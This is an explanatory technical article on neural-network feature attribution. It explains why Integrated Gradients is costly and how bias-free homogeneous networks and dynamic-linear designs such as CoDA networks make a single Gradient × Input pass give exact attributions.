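# Neural networks built so that cheap feature attributions are exact: bias-free, homogeneous and dynamic-linear designs

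## What attribution methods compute, and why exact answers are usually expensive

Feature attribution explains a single output of a neural network by dividing it among the network's inputs. For example, a photograph classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each object class. An attribution for the class "fireboat" gives every pixel a positive or negative number meant to represent its share of that score. Engineers use these numbers to check whether a model relies on the object or on its surroundings, and medical specialists can use them to find the part of a scan behind a diagnosis. For most networks, computing attributions that add up correctly takes many passes through the network, but some architectures need only one.

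The network is a function F that takes n input features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number. For a classifier, this number is usually the logit of one class, the raw score before it is turned into a probability. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of n contributions, one per feature, relative to a baseline, a second input x′ that represents the absence of a signal. They use a black picture for images and an all-zero embedding for text (the embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model). They argue that people also assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, because the contributions then divide up the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs.

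### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

For a linear model, F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the natural attribution to feature i is wᵢxᵢ. The bias term b belongs to no feature. In a deep network, the closest counterpart of wᵢ is the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly. One backward pass, the procedure used to compute derivatives during training, yields all n rates. The Gradient × Input method multiplies each rate by the value of its feature.

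Gradient × Input can fail even on a very small network. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input and one ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Their network computes F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Gradient × Input gives the only feature a score of zero, even though that feature moved the output from 0 to 1. This problem is usually called saturation.

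Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), replaces the gradient at the input with its average along the straight line from baseline to input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the small network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals F(2) − F(0). For any network that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, the IG scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. A drawback of the formula is that a feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores zero, as a black pixel does with a black baseline.

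Because empirical tests could not separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, Sundararajan and colleagues judged methods by axioms instead:

- Sensitivity (a): if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attributions.
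- Completeness: the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry preservation: features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.

IG satisfies all six. Gradient × Input fails sensitivity (a) and completeness, as the saturated network shows. Among methods that integrate the gradient along a single path from baseline to input, only IG preserves symmetry. Methods that average over several paths can also preserve it, and the Shapley value is one such average.

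The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. To compute it, we switch the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, record how much each switch changes the output, and average each feature's changes over every possible order. The result can differ from IG. For F = min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), IG assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

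Computing exact Shapley values by enumeration requires the network's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of its n input features. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that for several kinds of neural network the problem is intractable even in its simplest variant, where missing features take their values from one fixed baseline. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified SHAP* that an optimised enumeration ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card beyond about 20 features. Their algorithm, which bounds the output over many subsets together, computed exact values for tabular data with 25 features. It also handled one image of a digit, cut into 64 blocks, in 34 seconds, but only because the output was constant across very many subsets. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) instead describes a special architecture that yields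 Shapley values in a single forward pass.

### What the integral costs

IG takes far less computation than that, but its integral rarely has a usable closed form for a standard network, so software averages the gradient at m points along the line. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. In the one-ReLU network, a single kink halfway along the line is enough to make the estimate inaccurate when m is small. With an odd number m of evenly spaced points, the estimate is (m − 1)/m instead of 1, so five points give 0.8, and it takes 21 to come within 5 percent.

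A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders between pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a way to locate every border along a line, which makes the exact integral a finite sum with one gradient per piece. On three small image classifiers, with a black baseline, that sum needed on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 gradients. Sampling to within a 5 percent error needed only about 90 to 280 points, depending on the network and the summation rule, excluding images that needed more than 1,000.

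These figures fit the range that Sundararajan and colleagues give from experience, 20 to 300 steps for an error within 5 percent. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because that network was highly nonlinear. They advise users to check that the scores add up to the difference in output and to raise m if they don't. This check can pass while individual scores are still wrong, because errors of opposite sign on different features can cancel in the total. When Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped as soon as the sum was approximately right, the attributions still differed from the exact ones by 24 to 45 percent on average.

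The number of steps needed depends heavily on the model. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integration to routes through a network's interior, and the total was off by less than 1 percent even at the coarsest setting tested. On the vast majority of images, the list of most important routes at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with the list at 512 steps. Language models have needed more computation. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models needed about 500 steps before the error settled, and the paper used 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026), which compares a prompt with 128 reference inputs instead of a single baseline, reports 73,216 gradient evaluations for its final calculation alone.

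A few hundred passes are only a nuisance when explaining one prediction, but they become a serious problem when the attribution is part of training. An attribution prior is an extra term in the training objective that penalises unwanted attributions, such as high scores on features that the model should not use. It requires new attributions at every training step. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) cites a case in which IG made training thirty times slower. According to the paper, researchers previously had to choose between attributions that satisfy the axioms and attributions that are fast enough to train with.

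### The constant that Gradient × Input leaves out

Gradient × Input is fast enough, and in a ReLU network its error has an exact form. Take a network with one hidden layer, which computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. At any given input, each ReLU is either on, passing its value unchanged, or off, returning zero. Write this pattern as a diagonal matrix D(x) with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The ReLU step is then just multiplication by D(x), and the whole network becomes

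F(x) = W₂D(x)W₁x + W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂ = W(x)x + b(x)

Here W(x) = W₂D(x)W₁, and b(x) is the total contribution of the biases. Adding layers only lengthens the products. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives both terms for any depth, and the same form covers convolutional layers, skip connections, and average and max pooling. Each layer's bias reaches the output through the active units and weights of all later layers. So b(x) changes from one linear piece to the next, and a user can't subtract it as a single constant.

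Within a piece, the on-off pattern stays the same, so the gradient is W(x). Gradient × Input splits W(x)x exactly among the input features but leaves out b(x). With a zero baseline, the sum of its scores therefore differs from the required total by b(x) − b(0). In the one-ReLU network, W(x) = 1 and b(x) = 0 when x is below 1. Above 1, the unit switches off, W(x) drops to 0 and b(x) rises to 1. The network is then saturated, meaning that its whole output comes from the bias term.

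One response is to keep the network as it is and give the biases attributions of their own. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that a ReLU network with biases b₁, b₂, … satisfies

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂F/∂bⱼ

The proof treats every bias as a weight on an additional input that always equals 1, which turns the network into a larger one without biases. A single backward pass computes both sums, so the exact decomposition takes little compute. It is exact only if it counts every bias, including the constants from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals with averages stored during training. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

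The drawback is that part of the answer now concerns neurons rather than input features. At x = 2, the one-ReLU network's full-gradient scores are 0 for the input, 1 for the outer bias and 0 for the bias inside the ReLU. At x = 0.5, where b(x) is zero, the input gets 0.5 and the two biases get 1 and −1, which cancel. These bias scores are of no direct use to someone who wants to know which pixels mattered. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) takes a simpler approach, adding one column for b(x) next to the Gradient × Input scores so that each row sums exactly to its logit, but this single bias total doesn't correspond to any location in the image either.

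In convolutional networks, the bias scores of a layer form a spatial map, and Srinivas and Fleuret combine these maps into a picture they call FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each map, enlarge it to the size of the image and add the maps up. They acknowledge that the result is no longer exact, since the picture doesn't sum to the logit and doesn't fully account for the biases of fully connected layers. Other processing steps are also possible. Keeping the signs gave better results on a task that turns a handwritten 8 into a 3, but worse results on their main image tests.

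They also proved that some such loss is unavoidable for piecewise-linear functions in general. No map with one score per feature can both depend only on the local linear piece and allow the output to be recovered from the map and the input, because n scores cannot encode n weights and a bias. IG avoids this limit by giving up the local property, but it then has to examine the whole line. The proof makes an exception for piecewise-linear networks without bias terms. These networks have only the local weights to encode, and, as *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) also points out, their input attributions alone decompose the class score completely.

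### Two ways to design the problem away

The exception suggests changing the network instead of the attribution method, and there are two ideas for how to do it.

The first approach starts from the integral. If the gradient is the same at every point on the line from baseline to input, its average equals its value at the input, so IG needs only one gradient. Hesse and colleagues showed that networks whose output scales in proportion to their input have this property for the zero baseline, and that removing the bias terms from many common architectures is enough to obtain such networks. A looser version lets the gradient vary in a known way. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds networks for graph data from polynomial operations only. With L polynomial blocks, gradients at 2^(L−1) well-chosen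 points give the integral exactly, up to rounding, so three blocks need four gradients. The baseline can be any input.

The second idea starts from the form W(x)x + b(x) and requires b(x) to be zero, so that the network computes W(x)x. ReLU networks without biases meet this requirement. So does any network whose layers each multiply their input by a matrix computed from that input, because the stacked layers amount to one matrix applied to x. B-cos networks, whose layers shrink their output when weights and input point in different directions, are an example. The products of the entries in one row of W(x) with the input features then sum to the logit by construction, without an integral or a baseline. In networks such as B-cos, W(x) can change continuously with x, so it is generally not the gradient, and recovering it takes a modified backward pass that treats the input-dependent factors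 as constants.

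## Homogeneous networks: how removing biases makes one gradient equal Integrated Gradients

IG needs many gradients because the gradient of an ordinary network changes along the line from baseline to input. Hesse and colleagues looked for networks in which a single gradient is enough. They call a network efficiently axiomatically attributable with respect to a baseline x′ if IG from x′ can be computed in closed form with one forward and one backward pass. The definition has to specify a baseline because every differentiable network qualifies when x′ = x, since the line then has zero length and every feature scores zero.

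The condition they found concerns scaling. A function F is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying its input by a positive factor α always multiplies its output by α to the power k:

F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for every α > 0

The area of a rectangle, x₁x₂, has degree 2, because doubling both sides quadruples the area. The larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), has degree 1. The definition excludes negative factors because ReLU turns 3 into 3 but −3 into 0, so flipping the sign of its input does not flip the sign of its output. When k is positive, the output at the all-zero input must be zero, because doubling that input leaves it unchanged, which means F(0) = 2ᵏF(0). An all-zero baseline therefore always follows the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to choose a baseline with an output near zero.

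### The proof

Write Fᵢ(z) for the derivative of F with respect to its i-th input, measured at the point z. With a baseline of zeros, the points on the line are αx for α between 0 and 1, and the IG formula becomes

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∫₀¹ Fᵢ(αx) dα

The next step relates the gradient at αx to the gradient at x. Take the scaling condition F(αx) = αᵏF(x), hold α fixed and differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ. On the left, the chain rule brings out a factor of α, because a small change in xᵢ changes αxᵢ by α times as much:

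αFᵢ(αx) = αᵏFᵢ(x)

Dividing by α gives

Fᵢ(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹Fᵢ(x)

The gradient of a function of degree k is therefore homogeneous too, with degree k − 1. Substitute this into the integral. The factor Fᵢ(x) does not depend on α, so it moves outside:

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢFᵢ(x) ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = (1/k) xᵢFᵢ(x)

The right-hand side is Gradient × Input divided by k, and one backward pass at x supplies everything in it.

The division by α fails at α = 0, and the gradient may not exist there, because every unit in a ReLU network without biases is at its kink when the input is zero. Hesse and colleagues therefore start the integral at a small positive number β. The integral then equals (1 − βᵏ)/k, which approaches 1/k as β shrinks to zero. Border (2000), in *Euler’s Theorem for Homogeneous Functions*, shows that a homogeneous function is differentiable at αx exactly when it is differentiable at x. So if the network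 is differentiable at the input, it is also differentiable everywhere else on the line, except possibly at zero.

For degree 1, the factor αᵏ⁻¹ equals 1, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line. In a ReLU network without biases, each linear piece is a cone with its tip at the origin, so the straight line from zero to the input stays within the piece that contains the input. The exact integral therefore needs only one gradient. The ordinary classifiers that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured needed thousands because the lines crossed thousands of borders between linear pieces.

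For functions of higher degree k, Gradient × Input divided by k equals IG. For example, F = x₁x₂ has degree 2, and at the input (2, 3) its output is 6 and its gradient is (3, 2). Gradient × Input gives (6, 6), and dividing by 2 gives the correct IG scores, (3, 3). This fails when one function mixes several degrees. The polynomial networks of Feng and colleagues use the activation z + θz², whose terms have degrees 1 and 2. Each term would need its own divisor, but a single gradient gives only their sum, so these networks need several gradients.

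### Euler's theorem

The proof has a close relative in a classical theorem of calculus. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions holds that, for a differentiable function of degree k,

x₁F₁(x) + … + xₙFₙ(x) = kF(x)

Differentiating F(λx) = λᵏF(x) with respect to λ, with x held fixed, gives Σᵢ xᵢFᵢ(λx) = kλᵏ⁻¹F(x). Setting λ = 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢFᵢ(x) = kF(x), where the left-hand side is the sum of the Gradient × Input scores. For degree k = 1, this sum equals the output, which is completeness for a zero baseline.

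Srinivas and Fleuret had already derived this case for ReLU networks from the same scaling property. But Euler's theorem fixes only the total, and many different sets of scores have the same total. Hesse and colleagues added that each score equals the IG score. On such a network, Gradient × Input therefore satisfies all the axioms that IG satisfies, including sensitivity (a), which Gradient × Input violates on ordinary networks.

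Border also proves the converse of Euler's theorem, that a function satisfying the identity everywhere is homogeneous of degree k. Border assumes the function is differentiable, but the argument also works for ReLU networks, because they are continuous and a line crosses only finitely many kinks. So if the Gradient × Input scores of a ReLU network add up to its output at every input where the gradient exists, the network must be homogeneous of degree 1.

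Homogeneity also removes the saturation problem along the line from zero to the input. A degree-1 function satisfies F(αx) = αF(x), so its output grows linearly from zero to F(x) and cannot flatten out on the way, as the one-ReLU network did between 1 and 2. The function can still be flat in other directions, because homogeneity makes Gradient × Input agree with IG without changing how IG divides the credit. For example, min(x₁, x₂) has degree 1 but is flat in x₂ at the input (1, 3), so Gradient × Input gives x₂ a score of zero, just as IG did.

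Hesse and colleagues use the name X-DNN, written with a script X, for a network with F(αx) = αF(x) for all α ≥ 0. They call Gradient × Input on such a network X-Gradient to show that it has the guarantees of IG there. X-Gradient scores also scale with the input, so dimming an image shrinks every score by the same factor. They propose this scaling as a further axiom for attribution methods, arguing that people understand a model better when they can predict how it will respond to a change.

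### Building the network layer by layer

A deep network composes functions, and their degrees multiply. If the inner functions have degree k and the outer one has degree ℓ, scaling the input by α scales the inner results by αᵏ and the final result by αᵏˡ. Border's notes mistakenly give the degree as k + ℓ, but the square of a degree-3 function has degree 6, not 5. Because degrees multiply, a network made entirely of degree-1 layers has degree 1, whatever its depth. Squaring activations are possible in principle, but L layers of them produce degree 2ᴸ.

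Hesse and colleagues describe a layer as four operations in sequence: multiply by weights, add a bias, apply an activation function, and pool neighbouring values. The last two are optional, but each of the four needs its own check.

Scaling the input to a matrix multiplication scales the output by the same factor, so bias-free fully connected layers have degree 1. Bias-free convolutions also have degree 1 because they are matrix multiplications with shared weights.

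**Activations.** Multiplying a value by a positive factor α doesn't change its sign, so ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z). The same property holds for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant, and for PReLU, which learns that constant during training. More generally, an activation φ that acts on one value at a time is degree-1 only if it has one constant slope above zero and one below it, with both lines passing through the origin. This is because a degree-1 function must satisfy φ(z) = zφ(1) for every positive z, which is a straight line through the origin, and the same argument applies to negative z.

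The sigmoid fails this test because it maps 0 to 0.5. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many recent networks use, maps 0 to 0 but fails because its output doesn't scale in proportion to its input. It maps 1 to 0.84 and 2 to 1.95, whereas a degree-1 function that maps 1 to 0.84 would map 2 to 1.68. The hyperbolic tangent also maps 0 to 0 but fails because it levels off at 1.

Srinivas and Fleuret define an activation function's implicit bias as the height at which its tangent at the current input crosses the vertical axis. For ReLU and variants such as leaky ReLU, the tangent always passes through the origin, so the implicit bias is zero. For GELU at an input of 1, it is about −0.24. A GELU network with no bias parameters therefore still has implicit biases, which vary with the input and which Gradient × Input leaves out.

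**Pooling.** Average pooling is linear, and so are convolutions that skip positions to shrink the image. Max pooling picks the largest value in each neighbourhood. Multiplying all the values by a positive factor doesn't change which position has the largest one, so the output scales by the same factor. The same holds for min pooling.

**Skip connections** carry a signal past one or more layers, then add it to the later signal or concatenate the two. Both operations are linear, so they preserve homogeneity as long as the two signals have the same degree. If one has degree 1 and the other degree 2, their sum is not homogeneous, for the same reason that the activation z + θz² is not.

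**Biases.** Even a linear model, F(x) = ax + b, violates the scaling condition, because it returns b at the zero input, where a homogeneous function must return 0. Hesse and colleagues therefore remove the bias from every layer. In ax + b, the bias doesn't affect the gradient, so Gradient × Input and IG both give ax, which differs from the output only by b. The same applies to a bias on the final logit of a deep network. A bias before a ReLU is worse, because it moves the switching point away from zero. The unit can then turn on or off partway along the line from zero to the input, which changes the gradient.

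The softmax function that turns logits into probabilities is not homogeneous either, so Hesse and colleagues treat it as part of the training loss and explain the logit. Under these rules, removing the biases turns older designs (AlexNet, VGG networks and simple ReLU networks) into X-DNNs. Residual networks qualify in a variant that trains without normalisation layers, which raise separate problems.

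### One unit with and without its bias

A single ReLU with two inputs shows the effect of a bias. Let F(a, b) = ReLU(2a − b − 3), and take the input a = 3, b = 1. The value inside the ReLU is 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, so the unit is on and the output is 2. The gradient is (2, −1). Gradient × Input multiplies it by (3, 1) and gives (6, −1). These scores sum to 5, which is 3 more than the output because they leave out the bias of −3.

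IG averages the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). At the point (3α, α), the value inside the ReLU is 5α − 3, which is negative until α reaches 0.6. The gradient is therefore zero for the first 60 percent of the line and (2, −1) for the remaining 40 percent. The average gradient is (0.8, −0.4), and multiplying it by (3, 1) gives scores of 2.4 and −0.4, which sum to the unit's output of 2.

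Without the −3, the value inside the ReLU is 5α, which is positive whenever α is, so the unit is on along the whole line.

| | Output | Gradient × Input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2a − b − 3) | 2 | (6, −1) | (2.4, −0.4) |
| ReLU(2a − b) | 5 | (6, −1) | (6, −1) |

The Gradient × Input scores are the same in both rows, but they are correct only for the function without the bias. An engineer therefore can't explain an existing network by removing its biases. Doing so creates a different network that needs its own training, and the exact attributions describe only that network.

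With a single unit, both IG scores are 40 percent of the Gradient × Input scores, so one scaling factor would correct the error. With more units, no common factor exists. For ReLU(a − 1) + ReLU(b − 3) at the input (4, 4), Gradient × Input gives both features 4. The first unit is on for three quarters of the line and the second for one quarter, so IG gives them 3 and 1. The biases make the units switch on at different points along the line, and the gradient at the end of the line contains no information about where those points are.

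### Agreement on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues tested the equality on three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and the variant of ResNet-50 without normalisation. They trained each twice on ImageNet (about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories), once with biases and once without. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points. On the validation images, they then compared Gradient × Input with a numerical estimate of IG from a zero baseline, using 128 steps after finding that more made little difference on AlexNet. To measure the discrepancy, they divided the absolute difference between a feature's two scores by the absolute value of its IG score, then averaged over all features and images.

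| Mean relative difference from IG | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

A map that gave every pixel a score of zero would differ from IG by exactly 100 percent on this measure, so Gradient × Input on the ordinary VGG16 was hardly closer to IG than a blank map. The measure can somewhat exaggerate differences, because it weights every feature equally and divides by the IG score, which can produce very large percentages for features with IG scores near zero. But the difference almost vanishes for the networks without biases, even on the same measure.

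The theory predicts a difference of exactly zero, and Hesse and colleagues attribute the measured difference to error in the numerical approximation of IG. This error probably comes from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Rounding can push a unit whose value is almost zero to the wrong side of its switching point at some of the sampled inputs, and dividing by tiny IG scores then magnifies the effect. The number of steps can't be the cause, since a constant gradient has the same average at any number of steps.

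Rounding error can be small. For a network with biases, Armenta found that Gradient × Input plus the bias total matched the output to within 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The network must be in evaluation mode for such checks, because during training dropout switches off random units at each pass, so two passes over the same input use different networks.

In a bias-free network, the part above any hidden layer is itself homogeneous, so that layer's activations, each multiplied by its gradient, must also sum to the output, which can be checked at every layer. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* reports these sums for a photograph of a gazelle. In an ordinary ResNet-50 with an output of 18.3, the sums varied widely between layers and many were negative. After the biases were removed and the network was trained further, every layer's sum was 20.2, the same as the new output.

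### What linear models already showed

The agreement between attribution methods was known before 2021 for a much smaller class of models. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compared Gradient × Input, IG, occlusion, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP. Occlusion sets one feature to zero and records the change in output. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP pass the output back through the network layer by layer and divide each unit's share among the units that feed it.

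They illustrate the linear case with a model of two investments, which predicts capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so an additional dollar would earn more there. But the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. Gradient × Input computes these contributions, and in a linear model all the other methods give the same result.

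Ancona and colleagues call a method sensitive for subsets of size n if the scores of any n features add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. They proved that the five methods satisfy this for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five agree. In their experiments, a shallow network that classified film reviews came close to behaving linearly. Each word contributed almost independently of its context, and the methods gave matching scores.

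*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for a smooth enough model, any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals Gradient × Input plus a remainder, and that the remainder is zero when the model is linear.

X-DNNs extend the agreement to highly nonlinear networks, but only for some of the methods. Ancona and colleagues also showed that ε-LRP equals Gradient × Input in any ReLU network, and that it equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activations pass through the origin. Together with the result of Hesse and colleagues, this makes four of the five methods coincide on a ReLU network without biases. Occlusion remains the exception, because even in a homogeneous network a feature's exact score need not equal the effect of deleting it. In the example ReLU(2a − b) at (3, 1), the exact score for a is 6, but setting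 a to zero turns the unit off and lowers the output by only 5, from 5 to 0.

### Bias-free networks in image denoising

Researchers in image denoising removed biases for a different reason and arrived at the same formula. A denoising network estimates a clean image from a noisy image y. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, found that leading denoisers failed badly on noise levels outside their training range. They split the output of a ReLU denoiser into A(y)y + b(y), the same form as W(x)x + b(x) for a classifier. A(y) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. The term b(y) stayed small within the training range, but outside it b(y) grew sharply and the quality of the output collapsed.

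To fix this, they removed every additive constant, including the offsets in batch normalisation. They tried this on four types of network, including a plain 20-layer convolutional network and a U-Net, which processes the image at several scales, and compared each with an otherwise identical network that kept its biases. The bias-free versions continued to work well at noise levels outside their training range. One of them, trained only on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 on a 0 to 255 brightness scale, performed at state-of-the-art level at a standard deviation of 90.

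Homogeneity partly explains this. Scaling a noisy picture scales both the image and the noise, so for such a network, denoising a full-contrast picture at noise level 90 is the same problem as denoising a picture with one ninth of the contrast at level 10. The network was trained at level 10, so only the lower contrast is new.

Without biases, b(y) is zero and the output is exactly the Jacobian A(y) times the input. Each output pixel is then a weighted sum of the noisy input pixels, with the weights given by one row of A(y). The products of weights and pixel values are the Gradient × Input scores for that output pixel, and since the network has degree 1, they are also its IG scores with a black image as the baseline. Mohan and colleagues used the rows to study how the network removes noise and did not present the products as attributions. They saw that the network averages nearby pixels,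 over a wider area when there is more noise, and avoids averaging across the edges of objects. The weights in the rows they examined sum to one, as in a true average, although some are negative.

Newer architectures are harder to make homogeneous because more of their standard parts break the scaling rule. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, rebuilt ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, as a denoiser of degree 1 with about 820,000 parameters. The network uses leaky ReLU instead of the usual GELU, adds signals in its skip connections, and enlarges images by linear interpolation between pixels. Markou chose the first version of the ConvNeXt block because the second contains a normalisation step with a learned additive constant. Markou also replaced the standard normalisation layer, whose output does not grow with its input, with one that divides by a stored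 constant. That constant changes during training, so the network is homogeneous only after training ends.

Markou trained the network on noise levels up to about 64, and its performance degraded smoothly at levels up to 200. Markou did not train a version with biases, so this result alone can't show that homogeneity was responsible, but it is consistent with the paired comparisons of Mohan and colleagues.

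Markou's test of the finished network is the more useful part for attribution, and anyone can repeat it on a supposed X-DNN. The test scales the input by a factor α and compares the new output with α times the original output. For factors such as 1/2, 2 and 8, the relative error was exactly zero, because computers multiply by powers of two without rounding. For factors such as 0.3 and 3.7, it stayed below 0.0001. Adding a single standard normalisation layer raised the error to about 0.9, so Markou advises checking each trained network instead of trusting its design.

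## Dynamic-linear networks: from dynamic alignment units to B-cos layers

Dynamic-linear networks have the form W(x)x, so every output is a weighted sum of the input features, with weights W(x) that the network computes for each input. This form makes their attributions exact, whereas homogeneous networks have exact attributions because of how their output scales with their input.

ReLU networks without biases already have this form, but their weights can be hard to interpret. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, found that the Gradient × Input maps of several ordinary ResNets were noisy and revealed little about the objects in the pictures. They wanted weights that give exact sums and resemble what the network recognises. The exact sums follow from the algebra alone. Most of the design serves to encourage the resemblance,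 which has to come from training.

### One matrix for each input

A unit is dynamic linear if its output has the form

o = w(x)ᵀx = w₁(x)x₁ + … + wₙ(x)xₙ

In a dynamic-linear network, each weight may depend on the whole input in any way, whereas a linear model's weights are constants. For a given x, each weight is a number, and the contribution of feature j is wⱼ(x)xⱼ.

A layer is a set of such units that read the same input. With their weight vectors as the rows of a matrix, the first layer computes a₁ = W₁(x)x. The second layer computes a₂ = W₂(a₁)a₁, and substituting for the last a₁ gives W₂(a₁)W₁(x)x. After a forward pass both matrices contain only numbers, so we can multiply them. For three layers,

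F(x) = W₃(a₂)W₂(a₁)W₁(x)x = W(x)x

and the same substitution works at any depth. W(x) has one row for each class and one column for each input feature. Multiplying the entries of a row by the matching features gives the contribution map for that class. A different input changes every factor in the product, so it has its own W(x). Convolutional layers fit the scheme too, because a filter applied at one position is a row with zeros everywhere outside its patch.

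Multiplying only the first few matrices gives the pixels' contributions to a hidden unit, and multiplying only the last few gives a hidden layer's contributions to a logit.

The network can use a bias to compute the weights, because those weights are still multiplied by the input. Adding a bias to a unit's output would bring back the leftover term b(x).

### Dynamic alignment units

The networks in the 2021 paper, called CoDA networks (for Convolutional Dynamic Alignment), compute a fresh weight vector in every unit. For an input with d features, a unit computes

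w(x) = g(UVx + c), and then o = w(x)ᵀx

The matrix V compresses the input to r numbers, and U expands them back to d. The vector c is a learned bias of the harmless kind. The function g changes the length of a vector but not its direction. Böhle and colleagues use two versions of g. One rescales every vector to length 1. The other, called squashing, changes length ℓ to ℓ²/(1 + ℓ²), so a length of 3 becomes 0.9 and a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01.

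With either version, w(x) is never longer than 1. If θ is the angle between w(x) and x, the output therefore has a limit:

o = ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos θ ≤ ‖x‖

A dynamic alignment unit can approach its maximum output only by producing a weight vector that points in nearly the same direction as the input. It can't make up for poor alignment with longer weights, as an ordinary unit can by making its weights ten times longer to raise its output tenfold.

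A unit whose weights aligned with every input would be useless for classification. With the first version of g, if UV were the identity matrix and c were zero, the unit would return ‖x‖ for every input, whatever its pattern. Keeping r small prevents this. When c is zero, UVx always lies in a space of at most r dimensions, so the unit can match only a limited set of patterns. Maximising its average output over many inputs then makes it store the patterns that recur most often, much as principal component analysis does.

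Böhle and colleagues demonstrated this by training a rank-3 unit to maximise its average output over 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. After training, the three eigenvectors of UV (the directions that UV only stretches) showed the digits without the noise. The noise differed from copy to copy, so storing it would not have raised the average.

When a layer of these units was trained to classify noisy digits, its weights also reflected differences between the classes. The layer mistook one 3 with an extended top stroke for a 5, and the weights for the class "3" were negative along that stroke. The background noise carried no information about the class and did not appear in the weights.

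Deep CoDA networks classified images about as well as standard designs. One reached 93.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where published ResNets score around 93 percent. But computing a vector of d weights for every unit at every image position made training slow, and Böhle and colleagues reported no results on the full ImageNet dataset in their first paper.

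*Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021), a longer version of the work, gives a way to find the unit's output without computing its d weights. Without the bias c, the length of UVx is at most ‖U‖ × ‖Vx‖, where ‖U‖ is the square root of the sum of U's squared entries. Dividing by this bound still keeps the weight vector no longer than 1, and the output can then be computed from the dot product of Vx and Uᵀx, which have only r entries each. In one test on ImageNet images, this cut memory use from 30.0 to 9.7 gigabytes.

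In the longer paper, Böhle and colleagues also tested whether dynamic linearity is enough to make the maps useful. Their localisation test pastes nine images of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and scores each class by the share of positive contributions that fall on the correct image, so an evenly spread map scores 1/9. They took a trained ResNet-56, replaced more and more of its later layers with CoDA layers, and split the logit into contributions from different depths. The contributions located the correct image as long as every layer above the split was a CoDA layer, and the score dropped as soon as those layers included a ResNet block.

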